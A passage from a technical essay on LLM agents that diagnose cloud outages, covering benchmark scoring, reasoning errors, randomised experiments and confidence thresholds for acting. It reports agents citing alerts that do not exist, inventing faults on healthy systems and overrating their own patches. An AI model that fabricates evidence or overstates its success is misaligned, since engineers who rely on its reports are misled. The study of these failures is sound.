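Much of the difference comes from the scoring. Suppose only the database is at fault, and an agent lists the database followed by checkout. This is a success in RCAtlas, because the first answer is right, but a failure under the exact-set rule. When Fang and colleagues relaxed their rule to require at least one correct service, the average rose to 76.0%. Twelve of the RCAtlas cases come from OpenRCA 2.0, and on these the SQL agent and Codex named a root cause first 74% and 72% of the time. The models differed and twelve cases are few, but agents seem to have found a root cause at similar rates in the two studies.

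The stricter rule matters if an agent will act on its whole list, because restarting both the database and checkout would interrupt a healthy service. If the agent acts only on its first answer, the RCAtlas score is the better guide.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses a rule between the two. An agent scores zero if it misses any root cause. Otherwise, its score is the share of its answers that are root causes, so naming the database and checkout would score 50%. On 59 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47%, GPT-5.5 46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini averaged 83 steps per task and GPT-5.5 averaged 31. Agents that investigated for too long tended to add wrong answers, such as symptoms or the tool the researchers had used to inject the fault.

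The injection tool did cause the failure, so blaming it is not really a causal mistake. The benchmark counts it as wrong because the root cause is supposed to be the faulty part of the system itself. Engineers in a real outage also have to decide how far back to trace the causes, and the useful stopping point depends on what they can fix. For example, a server may have failed because of a bug, which exists because a test missed it.

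The original OpenRCA, with 335 failures, requires an agent to name the right component, the time the fault began and the reason for it. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists a score of 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The table sets the scoring rules side by side:

| Test | What earns full marks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | Every requested detail of the cause correct | 34.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| OpenRCA 2.0 | Exactly the right set of services | 20.7% (average of 11 models) |
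| ITBench-AA | Every root cause and nothing else | 47% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| RCAtlas | First answer correct | 87.0% (GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex) |

### Right answers without a valid explanation

Fang and colleagues also checked whether the agents could explain how the fault had spread. Because they had injected the faults, they could trace each one from cause to effect instead of inferring it from the symptoms. Agents named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified causal path in only 61.5%. About one in five correct identifications therefore lacked a valid explanation.

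Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, also describe correct diagnoses for which the agent had never collected the key evidence. An analysis of software repair cited in *DataTrace* (2026) found that 0.5% to 23.2% of successful fixes, depending on the model, came from a chaotic or unverified process. According to *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026), a grader using an answer key that names only the faulty component cannot tell reasoning from "keyword luck". The paper describes a set of 400 failures on which agents also earn marks for citing the right evidence.

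An agent with a wrong explanation can still propose a repair that helps, such as fixing a faulty database while being mistaken about how the fault reached the front end. But an engineer reviewing the proposed repair has little besides the explanation to judge it by. And an agent that blames the database because databases are usually at fault will be wrong whenever the cause is something else.

*Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) reports that a small language model always analysed how the fault might have spread, but its final answer departed from that analysis in 68% of runs.

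The researchers then gave the model a worked example from another incident. When both incidents had the same faulty component, accuracy rose from 16% to 56%. Accuracy was only 21% when the component names in the example were hidden, so most of the gain came from copying the name. When the example had a different cause, the model copied the wrong name 44% of the time and accuracy fell to 9%. Larger models may be less prone to this. Developers who show an agent past incidents should also test it on incidents where the old answer is wrong.

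### How the reasoning goes wrong

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran five models on all 335 cases of the original OpenRCA. They used the RCA-Agent harness, in which one agent directs the investigation without seeing the data, while another writes the code and sends back summaries. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every detail right in 12.5% of cases. Claude then classified the mistakes in the 1,675 runs, and the researchers checked its classifications. These were some of the most common mistakes in reasoning:

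| Mistake | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Misread what the data meant | 71.2% |
| Skipped a relevant metric or component | 63.9% |
| Took a symptom for the root cause | 39.9% |
| Relied on only one kind of telemetry | 26.9% |
| Did not check a finding against another source | 18.6% |

A run could contain several of these errors. Agents that misread the data typically gave a coherent explanation that the data did not support. Agents that blamed a symptom usually stopped at the first abnormal component they found and did not look for what had disturbed it.

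Kim and colleagues attribute the most common mistakes to the harness, because five quite different models all made them often. RCAtlas tests the same scripted harness, RCA-Agent, with newer models, and its results suggest that the harness and the model both matter. Switching from Luna to DeepSeek, a better model, nearly doubled RCA-Agent's score from 32.2% to 63.3%, but Codex scored higher with both models, reaching 68.9% with Luna and 85.6% with DeepSeek.

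Warning the agent about its mistakes did not help. On 70 of the bank cases, Kim and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 not to accept the first anomaly as the cause and not to skip whole categories of data. The agent repeated the warnings in its reasoning but still made the same mistakes. Separately, they required the agent to form a hypothesis for each kind of metric. It then looked at more of the data but misread it about as often. They recommend having a separate program check the agent's interpretation.

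In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) made the task easier by giving models ready-made alerts and a map of the system. They tested six open models with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters, all small or old by current standards. GPT-5 checked 3,073 records of the models' reasoning for 16 kinds of failure and found about five kinds per record.

The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* reports that the models' most common failures included citing alerts or readings that did not exist and relying on evidence too weak for their conclusion. Spurious causal attribution, claiming a link that neither the alerts nor the map supports, belongs to the same broad group of failures, which was the most common group on average. Models also mistook the component that reported a symptom for the one that caused it. All of them did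 this at broadly similar rates, which suggests that they lacked knowledge of how faults spread.

Models that fixed on one explanation too early were at least 15 percentage points less likely to be right. Difficult cases could produce both early fixation and wrong answers, so the fixation may not have caused the errors.

Another association in the same study is clearly misleading. Records in which a model confused a symptom with its source were *more* likely to contain a correct answer. Each model had to offer three hypotheses, and a record counted as correct if any of them was right. A model could name the true cause first and then add a symptom to fill the list, which put the mistake and a correct answer in the same record.

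Removing alerts from traces typically raised the share of these models' hypotheses that had both the right location and the right type of fault, by up to about seven points. Riddell and colleagues noticed that the models had focused on which services called each other and overlooked other connections, such as shared machines. Traces are good evidence about delays between services, but a weak model can give them too much weight.

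### Tests that simple rules can pass

A high score is impressive only if an agent could not have earned it by an easier method, such as guessing. RCAEval, which supplied 27 of the RCAtlas cases, injects faults into only five services in each system. An agent that knows which five can guess the faulty service correctly 20% of the time without looking at any telemetry.

SimpleRCA, which uses simple rules and no language model, did better still, scoring 55.6% on the RCAEval cases, but it scored zero on the 16 cases from three other datasets. Bi and colleagues cite earlier audits that also found high scores on some benchmarks for simple rules or for guesses made without telemetry. Codex scored 90.1% on the RCAEval cases, well above SimpleRCA, but that lead is smaller than its lead over random guessing.

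Averages can also hide large differences between systems. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn that engineers often assume the method with the best overall score is best for their own system. In RCAtlas, Codex's score ranged from 52.8% on one dataset to 96.7% on another. On the 14 cases from the original OpenRCA, NSigma did slightly better than the one-shot harness (57.1% against 56.3%). These groups are too small to rank methods reliably, but the range gives companies a reason to test an agent on past failures in their own systems.

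Traversal, a monitoring company, argues in *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* that some OpenRCA cases lack the evidence needed to single out the official cause. If so, an agent can only get these cases right by luck, and it gets no credit for correctly declining to answer.

Other tests have become too easy for the newest models. On *RCA Bench*, a set of prepared cases from Edge Delta, another monitoring company, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have perfect scores. GPT-5.4 scored 0.845 out of 1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.446. Models have improved since the ones Kim and Riddell tested, but a dozen now score above 0.96 on RCA Bench, so it can no longer show which of them would handle a messy outage best.

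### False alarms on healthy systems

Most of these tests cannot measure how often an agent blames a component when nothing is wrong. RCAtlas also rewards guessing, because giving no answer scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. With Luna, mABC declared the cause undetermined in 42 of 89 cases. This counted against it because every case contained a fault, but the same caution would be valuable on a healthy system.

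Monitors in real systems sometimes raise alarms when there is no fault. In Microsoft's generative AI services, 11% of incidents are false alarms. At that rate, an agent that finds the root cause of 87% of real failures but names a cause for every incident would be right in about 77% of all incidents (0.89 × 87%).

The problem is greater for an agent that watches a system continuously. If it reviews the telemetry every ten minutes and invents a fault in 2% of reviews when the system is healthy, it will produce about three false diagnoses a day. If the system has one real failure a month, that is around 90 false diagnoses for every real failure.

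Causely's study is one of the few to test whether agents name a root cause when there is none. When asked for the root cause in the healthy version of the application, agents should have answered that there wasn't one, but some built false causal chains from old or unrelated telemetry. Causely sells software meant to prevent such mistakes and tested only one defect in one application, so its study is evidence that agents make these mistakes, but not of how often they would make them elsewhere.

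RCA Bench includes incidents with no cause in the code, and GPT-6 Astra's perfect score covers those cases too. This is somewhat reassuring, but something was still wrong in those incidents, so they don't show how often an agent would name a cause when nothing is wrong. Engineers can measure that false-alarm rate directly by giving an agent telemetry from days without incidents, asking what caused the problem, and counting how often it names a cause.

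### A broken cache mistaken for heavy traffic

In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at a London software conference in March 2026, the Anthropic engineer Alex Palcuie described using Claude to investigate its own outages. While Claude writes a reply, its servers cache calculations about the text so far, so that they don't have to repeat them for each new word. One kind of outage begins when the servers lose this cache and have to process many prompts again. On the monitoring graph, requests roughly double just as errors appear, and both later fall together.

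Claude concluded every time it saw such a graph that traffic had grown and the service needed more servers. Palcuie had corrected it six or seven times. Losing the cache made the servers repeat work, which led to the errors, so the extra requests were a symptom. Adding servers might absorb some of the load, but the cache would still be broken. The number of prompts arriving from customers should distinguish the two explanations, because it would rise if demand had grown but not if the servers were repeating old work.

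Palcuie found that a note in Claude's instructions fixed this mistake but did not stop Claude from confusing correlation with causation elsewhere. The warnings from Kim and colleagues had similarly failed to help. Newly hired engineers tended to believe Claude's explanation. According to a summary of The Register's report on the talk, *Claude can't save itself* (2026), AI-written reviews of past incidents looked convincing but missed the systemic failures behind them.

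The talk does not name the model that made the cache mistake. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) shows that those two models were in service the month before, so the model was probably one of them or an earlier one. Newer models may do better, and one engineer's experience is not enough to estimate an error rate.

Palcuie also described a clear success from New Year's Eve, when errors were rising on the service that runs Claude Opus 4.5. Claude found that a bug appeared when a request contained exactly 22 images, and that about 200 accounts had begun sending such requests at the same time. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them still unused, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug and not alerted the team that handles abuse.

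In the fraud case, Claude could query the error records, read the code and inspect the failing requests, and each step narrowed down the possible explanations. In the cache case, it was interpreting a graph of requests and errors that rose and fell together. Luna's success with the silent inventory service also depended on a log line that named the service. A graph of two correlated streams has no such line, and more traffic could plausibly explain both.

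## Testing a suspected cause by experiment

A broken cache and a surge in traffic can produce the same graph, so Claude could not have corrected its mistake by looking at more graphs like it. An agent with access to the system can also change the suspected cause and see what happens. How much it learns depends on how it decides when and where to make the change.

### Why a coin flip removes confounding

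In the autoscaler example, extra servers looked harmful because the autoscaler added them when load was high. Suppose a coin flip decides when to add them instead. The coin flip doesn't depend on load, so high load is equally common with and without extra servers. Errors now occur in 22.5% of periods with extra servers and 30% of periods without them, which are the true error rates for always adding servers and never adding them. The agent doesn't need a record of load, or even to suspect that load matters.

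To see why this works in general, let A be the action, Y the outcome, and U everything else that affects Y and that A does not change, whether or not a stream records it. In any data,

P(Y | A = a) = Σ_u P(Y | a, u) P(u | a).

The last term, P(u | a), introduces confounding because the circumstances U differ between cases where the agent acted and cases where it did not. If a coin flip decides whether the agent acts, P(u | a) equals P(u), and the sum equals P(Y | do(A = a)).

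The two sides match only on average, so in a short experiment one side may get more of the busy periods by chance. This error shrinks as data accumulates, but the error from confounding does not. If the periods are independent, an agent would need about 540 of them on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 22.5% and 30%.

### When an agent's own actions count as experiments

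A tool call can count as an experimental intervention, but it doesn't automatically, so an agent that has restarted services hundreds of times may still have little experimental data. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) counts an action on X as an intervention if the agent's decision alone sets X and that decision does not depend on X's usual causes or on chance disturbances to X.

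An agent that restarts services only when errors rise fails the condition, because the problem that prompts the restart also affects what happens next. If the agent restarts a service every time errors pass a threshold, its history has no cases where it left such a service alone, so no amount of history can show what would have happened without the restart.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent facing the same alert twice might restart the service once and wait the other time. According to the 2026 paper *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, if the log preserves everything the agent had seen, the remaining variation in its choice is random and works like a small experiment. This fails if the harness shortens the agent's history to save space, because the choice may have depended on something no longer in the log. The environment must also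 be reproducible, which is rarely true of a live outage.

It is simpler for the harness to make the random choice. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) describes a design in which a program intervenes with probability one half at each eligible point in an agent's run, for example by having someone review a proposed tool call. Earlier interventions may change what the agent does later, but each new decision is still random given the history so far. A harness could randomize restarts in the same way whenever waiting a few minutes is safe.

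The harness should also record the action the agent intended to take. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes interrupting an agent just before it acts and noting its intended action before randomising. The harness can then measure the effect of a restart in the cases where the agent would have chosen one, which can differ from the average effect. Extra servers lowered errors by 9.5 points when the autoscaler would have added them, but by 7.5 points overall.

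Agents can also misread their own past actions. Suppose a model learned from logs in which engineers restarted a service only after finding a memory leak. If the model restarts a service without checking for a leak and later sees the restart in its history, it may infer that there was one. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such mistakes delusions and shows that they can arise when a hidden factor influenced the actions in the training data. The remedy is for the model to treat its own restart as an intervention, which is evidence about the restart's effects but not about whether there was a leak.

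### "We restarted it and it recovered"

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 30% chance that a memory leak is making a service fail. It restarts the service. If the diagnosis is right, the service recovers with probability 95%. If it is wrong, the service still recovers with probability 60%, because many problems pass on their own and a restart clears many others. The service recovers. By Bayes' rule,

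P(leak | recovery) = (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.285 / 0.705 ≈ 40%.

The diagnosis is still probably wrong. If the service had not recovered, the probability that the leak was the cause would have fallen to 5%, so this test is much better at ruling out the leak than at confirming it. Three recoveries in three independent incidents, all with the same suspected cause, would raise the probability only to 63%.

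The result depends heavily on how often services recover when the diagnosis is wrong. If that rate were 20% instead of 60%, one recovery would raise the probability that the diagnosis is right to 67%. Chen and colleagues found in the records of Microsoft's generative AI services that 19.7% of incidents were real but ended without a fix. More would probably have ended that way if engineers had not fixed them first. Restarting or rebuilding a component resolved only 3.1% of incidents.

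Agents also tend to act when readings are at their worst, and milder readings usually follow extreme ones. If readings ten minutes apart have a correlation of 0.5, an error count three standard deviations above normal will average only 1.5 above normal ten minutes later, even if nobody acts.

A comparison group helps to separate these explanations. Suppose two servers have the same trouble, and the agent restarts one of them, chosen at random. If there is a leak, an untouched server recovers only 10% of the time. If there isn't, a server recovers 60% of the time with or without a restart. For simplicity, assume that the servers recover independently:

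| Result | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|
| The restarted server recovers, with no comparison | 40% |
| The restarted server recovers and the other does not | 60% |
| Both recover | 10% |
| Three pairs, and only the restarted servers recover | 95% |

Comparing restarted servers with untouched ones is even more useful when the servers do not recover independently. If a problem in a shared database ends, ten restarted servers may all recover at once, which looks like ten confirmations that restarting works. Seeing the untouched servers recover at the same moment would show that the restarts only coincided with the recovery.

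A comparison group shows whether restarting the servers helped, but it doesn't confirm that a leak was the cause, because a restart would also help if the cause were a stuck queue. To test the diagnosis, the agent needs an action that helps only if the diagnosis is right, such as blocking the requests suspected of causing the leak.

The computer maker Lenovo has used recovery as proof of a diagnosis on a large scale. *OpsAgent* (2025) describes an agent system that handled 10,492 incidents there in 53 days, with a reported accuracy of 84.09%. A diagnosis counted as correct if engineers confirmed it through a successful fix. This test is reasonable for many incidents. In one example, a database's log showed that the disk was full, and the service recovered after engineers freed some space. Full disks rarely clear without intervention, so the recovery was good evidence for the diagnosis.

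The same rule will count some wrong diagnoses as correct when incidents can resolve on their own. OpsAgent could also retry difficult incidents, on which its accuracy was 54%, up to three times. If 20% of incidents recovered after each attempt for unrelated reasons, three wrong diagnoses in a row would have a 49% chance of producing at least one false confirmation. The agent was then trained on the confirmed cases. Chang and Geng use the term "reward entrenchment" for the danger that rewarding an agent for good outcomes also reinforces any wrong explanation that happened to precede them.

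### Experiments in live systems

The simplest experiment is to change a random subset of machines and compare them with the rest. If the effect is large, a few machines are enough. Suppose eight servers are failing, the agent restarts four of them at random, and exactly those four recover. There are 70 ways to choose four servers out of eight, so if restarts made no difference, the agent would have had a 1 in 70 chance of picking exactly the four that recovered.

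Some changes, such as a new rule for distributing traffic, affect the whole system at once. The agent can test such a change by switching it on and off over successive periods. It should choose the order at random, because a regular schedule may coincide with a backup or some other recurring event.

In a staged rollout, engineers apply a change to one group of machines at a time. If the order is random, the machines still waiting serve as the comparison group. If engineers start with the least important machines, as they often do for safety, the early machines may differ from the later ones.

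Fault injection tests a diagnosis by deliberately introducing the suspected cause. If the agent suspects that a slow database is causing errors, it can slow down the database in a test copy of the system and see whether the same errors appear. If they do, a slow database can cause such errors, though something else may have caused the current ones. If they do not, the diagnosis is in doubt, unless the test copy lacks something the errors depend on, such as real traffic.

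All of these designs can give wrong answers when one unit affects another. Suppose ten servers each receive 100 requests a second, and a new setting makes five of them refuse a fifth of their requests, which then go to the other five. The changed servers now handle 80 requests a second and the unchanged ones 120, so the setting seems to cut load by a third. If all ten servers used the setting, there would be no unchanged servers to take the refused requests.

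Statisticians call this interference. One solution is to randomise whole groups that do not share traffic, such as data centres, but that leaves far fewer units to compare. With four data centres, there are only six ways to choose two, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in six.

When an agent tests a change by switching it on and off, the effects of one period may carry over into the next. Suppose a setting lowers errors by 10 points, and half of this effect lasts through the next period. If on and off periods alternate, errors are still 5 points lower in every off period, so the measured effect is only 5 points. The agent can ignore data from the first part of each period or make the periods longer, but then the experiment takes more time.

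Time is often the main constraint. The autoscaler experiment requires 1,080 five-minute periods, which would take almost four days. That is acceptable for tuning an autoscaler but too slow for an outage, when an experiment can succeed only if the effect is large, as in the example of the eight servers.

Experiments can also do damage. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers responded to past incidents, describes a full restart that temporarily disconnected millions of users. In another incident, engineers undid a faulty change, which left a combination of settings that nobody had tested together and caused a further failure. Most responders did little testing because the problem was urgent. One team, facing only a partial outage, first tried its fix outside the live system and waited for a quiet hour to apply it.

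The same study found that fixing the original cause does not always end an incident, because the failures it set off may need separate repairs. An agent that sees no recovery should therefore check whether something else is keeping the service down before rejecting the diagnosis.

### ACED: repairing a system in 15 experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find a cause by choosing their own experiments. In the main part of the benchmark, ACED-Repair, the output of a simulated system such as a greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward has dropped. The agent has about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Some controls act on the cause, some only relieve symptoms, some do harm and some do nothing.

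One of the systems is a greenhouse where plants get about 12 pulses of water a day instead of the optimal 25.6. This shortfall causes a hidden nutrient problem that damages the leaves. Soil moisture and leaf canopy temperature correlate with yield, but only because both depend on when the crop was planted, which no signal records. Correcting the watering raises yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre a week.

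The agent proceeds in up to 32 turns. In each turn it can do one of four things:

- measure 400 units, such as plants, as they are currently running
- set any combination of controls on 400 new units and observe the results
- run code on the data so far
- submit a repair and an explanation.

It can run 15 experiments in total. It normally sees only the latest result and its own notes from the previous turn.

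The names and numbers in ACED are realistic, but the researchers assigned each control's causal role at random. The agent therefore can't rely on general knowledge of greenhouses and must find the cause by experiment.

A repair passes if it achieves at least 90% of the best known repair's improvement. The score uses the system's true output, which the agent never sees. The explanation passes separately if it mostly identifies the signal that tracks the hidden cause, the misleading correlates, and the direction in which each useful control works.

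Averaged over three runs on 54 systems, GPT-6 Astra passed on both the repair and the explanation in 43% of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every open-weight model stayed below 4%. Results varied considerably between runs, with Sol scoring 43%, 22% and 31%.

The table shows how often the repair alone passed for each of the nine causal structures. The Opus figures come from one run on a larger set of 540 systems. Each figure for the GPT models comes from only 18 attempts.

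| What makes the cause hard to find | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common cause makes an irrelevant variable look important | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| The records leave out some of the units | 56% | 50% | 58% |
| The correlation points in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Only one control reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| One control improves the reported output but not the true output | 78% | 72% | 72% |
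| Too much of the remedy is as bad as too little | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| A remedy helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

### A script that starts from correlations

Across the 54 systems, Astra's repairs passed 53% of the time, and a simple script's passed 51% of the time. The script takes one batch of measurements, ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the output, and tests the top three by raising and lowering each one. It then searches for the best level of the one or two that worked. On the larger set of 540 systems, the script repaired 52.8% and Opus repaired 36.5%.

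The script uses correlations, the kind of evidence that misleads agents, only to decide what to test. Controls that correlate with the output without causing it fail the test. Running a causal discovery algorithm first, instead of ranking controls by correlation, did slightly worse (46% repaired), and trying controls at random repaired only 13%.

The script has some advantage in the comparison because it keeps all its data in memory, while the agents rely on notes. It also could not explain its repairs well. Still, an agent that cannot beat the script adds little to the repair itself. A harness could run such a script first whenever tests are safe and use few resources.

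### Where the investigations stopped

Because the simulator can score every combination of controls that an agent tried, the researchers could see how far each investigation got. These figures come from each model's first run:

| Model | Tested a useful control on its own | Also in the right direction | Ran a working repair | Recommended one | Also explained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
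| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 59% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The GPT models nearly always found a control that mattered, but their failed repairs most often lacked a second control or used the wrong level. Opus had trouble at an earlier step. It often never tested a useful control by itself, so it could not tell which of its changes had made the difference. Across all 12 models, agents that ran a working repair later recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct explanation.

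Every model failed on almost all systems with two independent causes, because agents rarely recommended a repair for both. If each cause accounts for half of the loss, correcting one produces a clear improvement, and an agent may spend its remaining experiments adjusting that control instead of looking for the other cause. Its repair then recovers only half of the loss, so it fails. In the systems with subgroups, Opus found exactly the right treatment for each subgroup three times, but each time it omitted the repair for the second cause. The script failed on all systems of both kinds.

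This weakness matters because real outages often have several causes, as Microsoft's did. An agent could guard against it by checking how much of the loss its repair leaves unexplained. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check on an older model, which had to work out how the properties of a simulated crystal affect one another. Agents typically stopped with about half their experiments unused, even when their conclusions contradicted their own data. Requiring them to check for such contradictions raised accuracy from 48% to 60%.

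Some ACED agents did better when they could see their full conversation history instead of only their notes. Astra's repair rate rose from 50% to 65%, and the share of systems it both repaired and explained rose from 41% to 56%. For Qwen3.8-27B, that share rose from 4% to 19%. Opus repaired more systems (52% instead of 39%) but explained hardly any more of them, and Sol did not improve. The exact gains are uncertain because these are single runs, and Sol's results differed by 20 points between runs with the same setup.

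A larger budget also helped Opus. With 30 experiments instead of 15, it repaired and explained 30% of systems instead of 17%.

### When the question names the comparison

In the second part of the benchmark, ACED-Query, the agent answers specific causal questions, such as which treatment improves one outcome without harming another. The agent can still request measurements and experiments, but the question specifies the effect or decision to examine. On yes-or-no questions, nine of 17 models scored at least 96% with some version of the harness. On a harder set of questions, which required decisions or lists of causes, Opus reached 94%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%.

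Gemini almost never repaired a system in ACED-Repair, so answering a well-defined causal question is different from working out which question to ask. Astra showed the opposite pattern. It was the best at repairs but scored between 41% and 77% on the harder questions, depending on the harness. Guessing without data scored 45%. ACED-Query is also easier because it has no hidden variables. In both parts, experiments are harmless and one batch cannot affect another, so neither tests how agents handle risk or interference.

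In ACED-Query, the hardest decisions had a safety condition: the agent had to improve one outcome without harming another. Average accuracy across all models on these decisions was between 45% and 55%. A repair agent often faces such decisions, because restarting one service can overload the next.

### Why other benchmarks give different results

Agents can be excellent experimenters when feedback is quick and direct. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight AI research tasks while a separate agent wrote the code. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model had relevant knowledge of these real research problems, and for each attempt it saw a score that closely matched the goal. In most ACED systems the reported output also tracked the goal, but Opus could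 not rely on background knowledge to decide what to test.

Agents do worse when the feedback is biased. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026), agents design drones, send them out in small batches, and see the damage only on those that return. In one scenario, a working antenna attracts enemy fire, so most surviving drones have broken antennas, and an agent may wrongly conclude that it should strengthen the antenna. The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, achieved 68% survival, compared with 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. Between 5% and 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. These models are now old, but current agents face the same problem when crashed servers send no logs.

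Unlike ACED, *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) recorded every relevant variable, so there were no hidden causes. Agents had a fixed budget for measurements and experiments, and had to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names. GPT-6 Astra found exactly the right set every time, but so did a script that ran regressions on ordinary measurements, without any experiments.

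Weaker models often changed one variable without holding the others fixed. Such an experiment shows whether the variable affects the outcome, but not whether it does so directly. An agent looking for a repair usually only needs to know whether there is an effect, so some of these failures would be harmless in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also misread such results when the researchers supplied them. It found the right set in 9 of 15 systems, compared with 14 when the experiments had held the other variables fixed.

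With 125 times the budget, Sonnet's success rate rose from 17% to 78%, mainly because it tested more variables. It held the other variables fixed at least once in only 15% of attempts. Written instructions changed this behaviour with fewer resources. Given a five-step procedure, three models that had never run a controlled experiment ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per task on average, and they found the right set in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems.

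## What an agent should have to show before it acts

An agent cannot run an experiment on every suspected cause, because experiments take time and some do damage. It will eventually have to choose between acting on an uncertain diagnosis and leaving the system alone. How sure it should be before acting depends on how much the action would help if the diagnosis is right and how much harm it would do if the diagnosis is wrong.

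### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right. Suppose the action brings a benefit B if it is right, does harm H if it is wrong, and costs c either way. The expected gain from acting is

pB − (1 − p)H − c,

which is positive when

p > (H + c) / (B + H).

Suppose a successful repair is worth 10. Restarting one of several identical servers does little harm if the server was healthy. With H = 1 and c = 0.5, the agent should restart it if p is above 1.5/11, or about 14%. A database failover, which makes a backup copy the main database, can lose recent data. With H = 100 and c = 1, the threshold is 101/110, or about 92%. An agent that is 50% sure should restart the server but not fail over the database.

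The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but the agent can often investigate further. If it is 80% sure of its diagnosis, failing over immediately has an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 1 = −13, so it would do nothing. If a check could settle the diagnosis, the agent would fail over only when it was right, for an expected gain of 0.8 × (10 − 1) = 7.2, so the check is worth up to 7.2. Before a restart, the same check is worth only 0.3, because it would raise the expected gain from 7.3 for restarting immediately to 7.6.

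### Why benchmark accuracy is not enough

The threshold is useful only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated. Of all the diagnoses it calls 80% likely, about 80% must be right.

Benchmark accuracy does not show whether an agent can tell its more reliable diagnoses from its less reliable ones. The first cause that Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol named was a root cause in 87% of the RCAtlas cases. If it gave every diagnosis a probability of 87%, it would be perfectly calibrated on those cases. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a constant probability gives no information about which answers are right. The agent would also never be sure enough to fail over a database. If it could instead pick out 60% of its diagnoses as 97% reliable and the other 40% as 72% reliable, its overall accuracy would still be 87%, but it could fail over a database when its diagnosis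 was in the first group.

Some benchmark scores do not measure how often a model identifies the right cause. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) describes an outage caused by a load balancer setting, which a model blamed on a vague backend problem. The answer still scored well because the grading counted words it shared with the official report.

Asking the agent how sure it is does not solve the problem. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents write patches for 100 programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated the probability that it worked:

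| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Engineers can correct an agent's estimates that its patches will work by looking up how often it was right when it gave similar estimates in the past. This almost eliminated the calibration error for GPT-5.2 Codex. However, when one patch worked and another failed, the agent gave the working patch a higher estimate only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The corrected estimates would therefore be close to 35% for nearly every patch, which is accurate on average but of little use for choosing between patches.

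Telling the reviewers to look for bugs helped more with some models than others. Across all three, the share of failed patches that reviewers rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. These models are old, and the tasks were programming, not diagnosis. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that 11 models were also overconfident on average on reasoning tasks, most of all on hard ones. An agent that relies on its own confidence may therefore be too willing to act in the most difficult incidents.

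*ARGUS* (2026) reports that an early version of its diagnosis agent stated confidence scores that were uncalibrated and varied between runs of the same case. The developers replaced these scores with a confidence label, which a program assigns based on how many of the agent's tool calls succeeded and how many other sources, such as similar past incidents, contributed. The label is consistent, but it measures how much evidence the agent gathered, not whether the evidence supports the diagnosis.

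A company can turn such labels into probabilities by recording how often each one was right. If the agent gave its top label to 36 past diagnoses and all were right, the company can be 95% confident that such diagnoses are right more than 92% of the time. If one was wrong, the company needs 58 diagnoses in total to be as confident. Few companies have had that many comparable incidents that would have called for a database failover.

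### Fixing a system before diagnosing it

Reliability engineers often restore a service first and look for the cause later. If errors began right after a release, they undo the release without first finding out which change was faulty, because they only need to know that undoing it will help. This is justified when a step takes little effort and can be reversed, because such a step requires less evidence.

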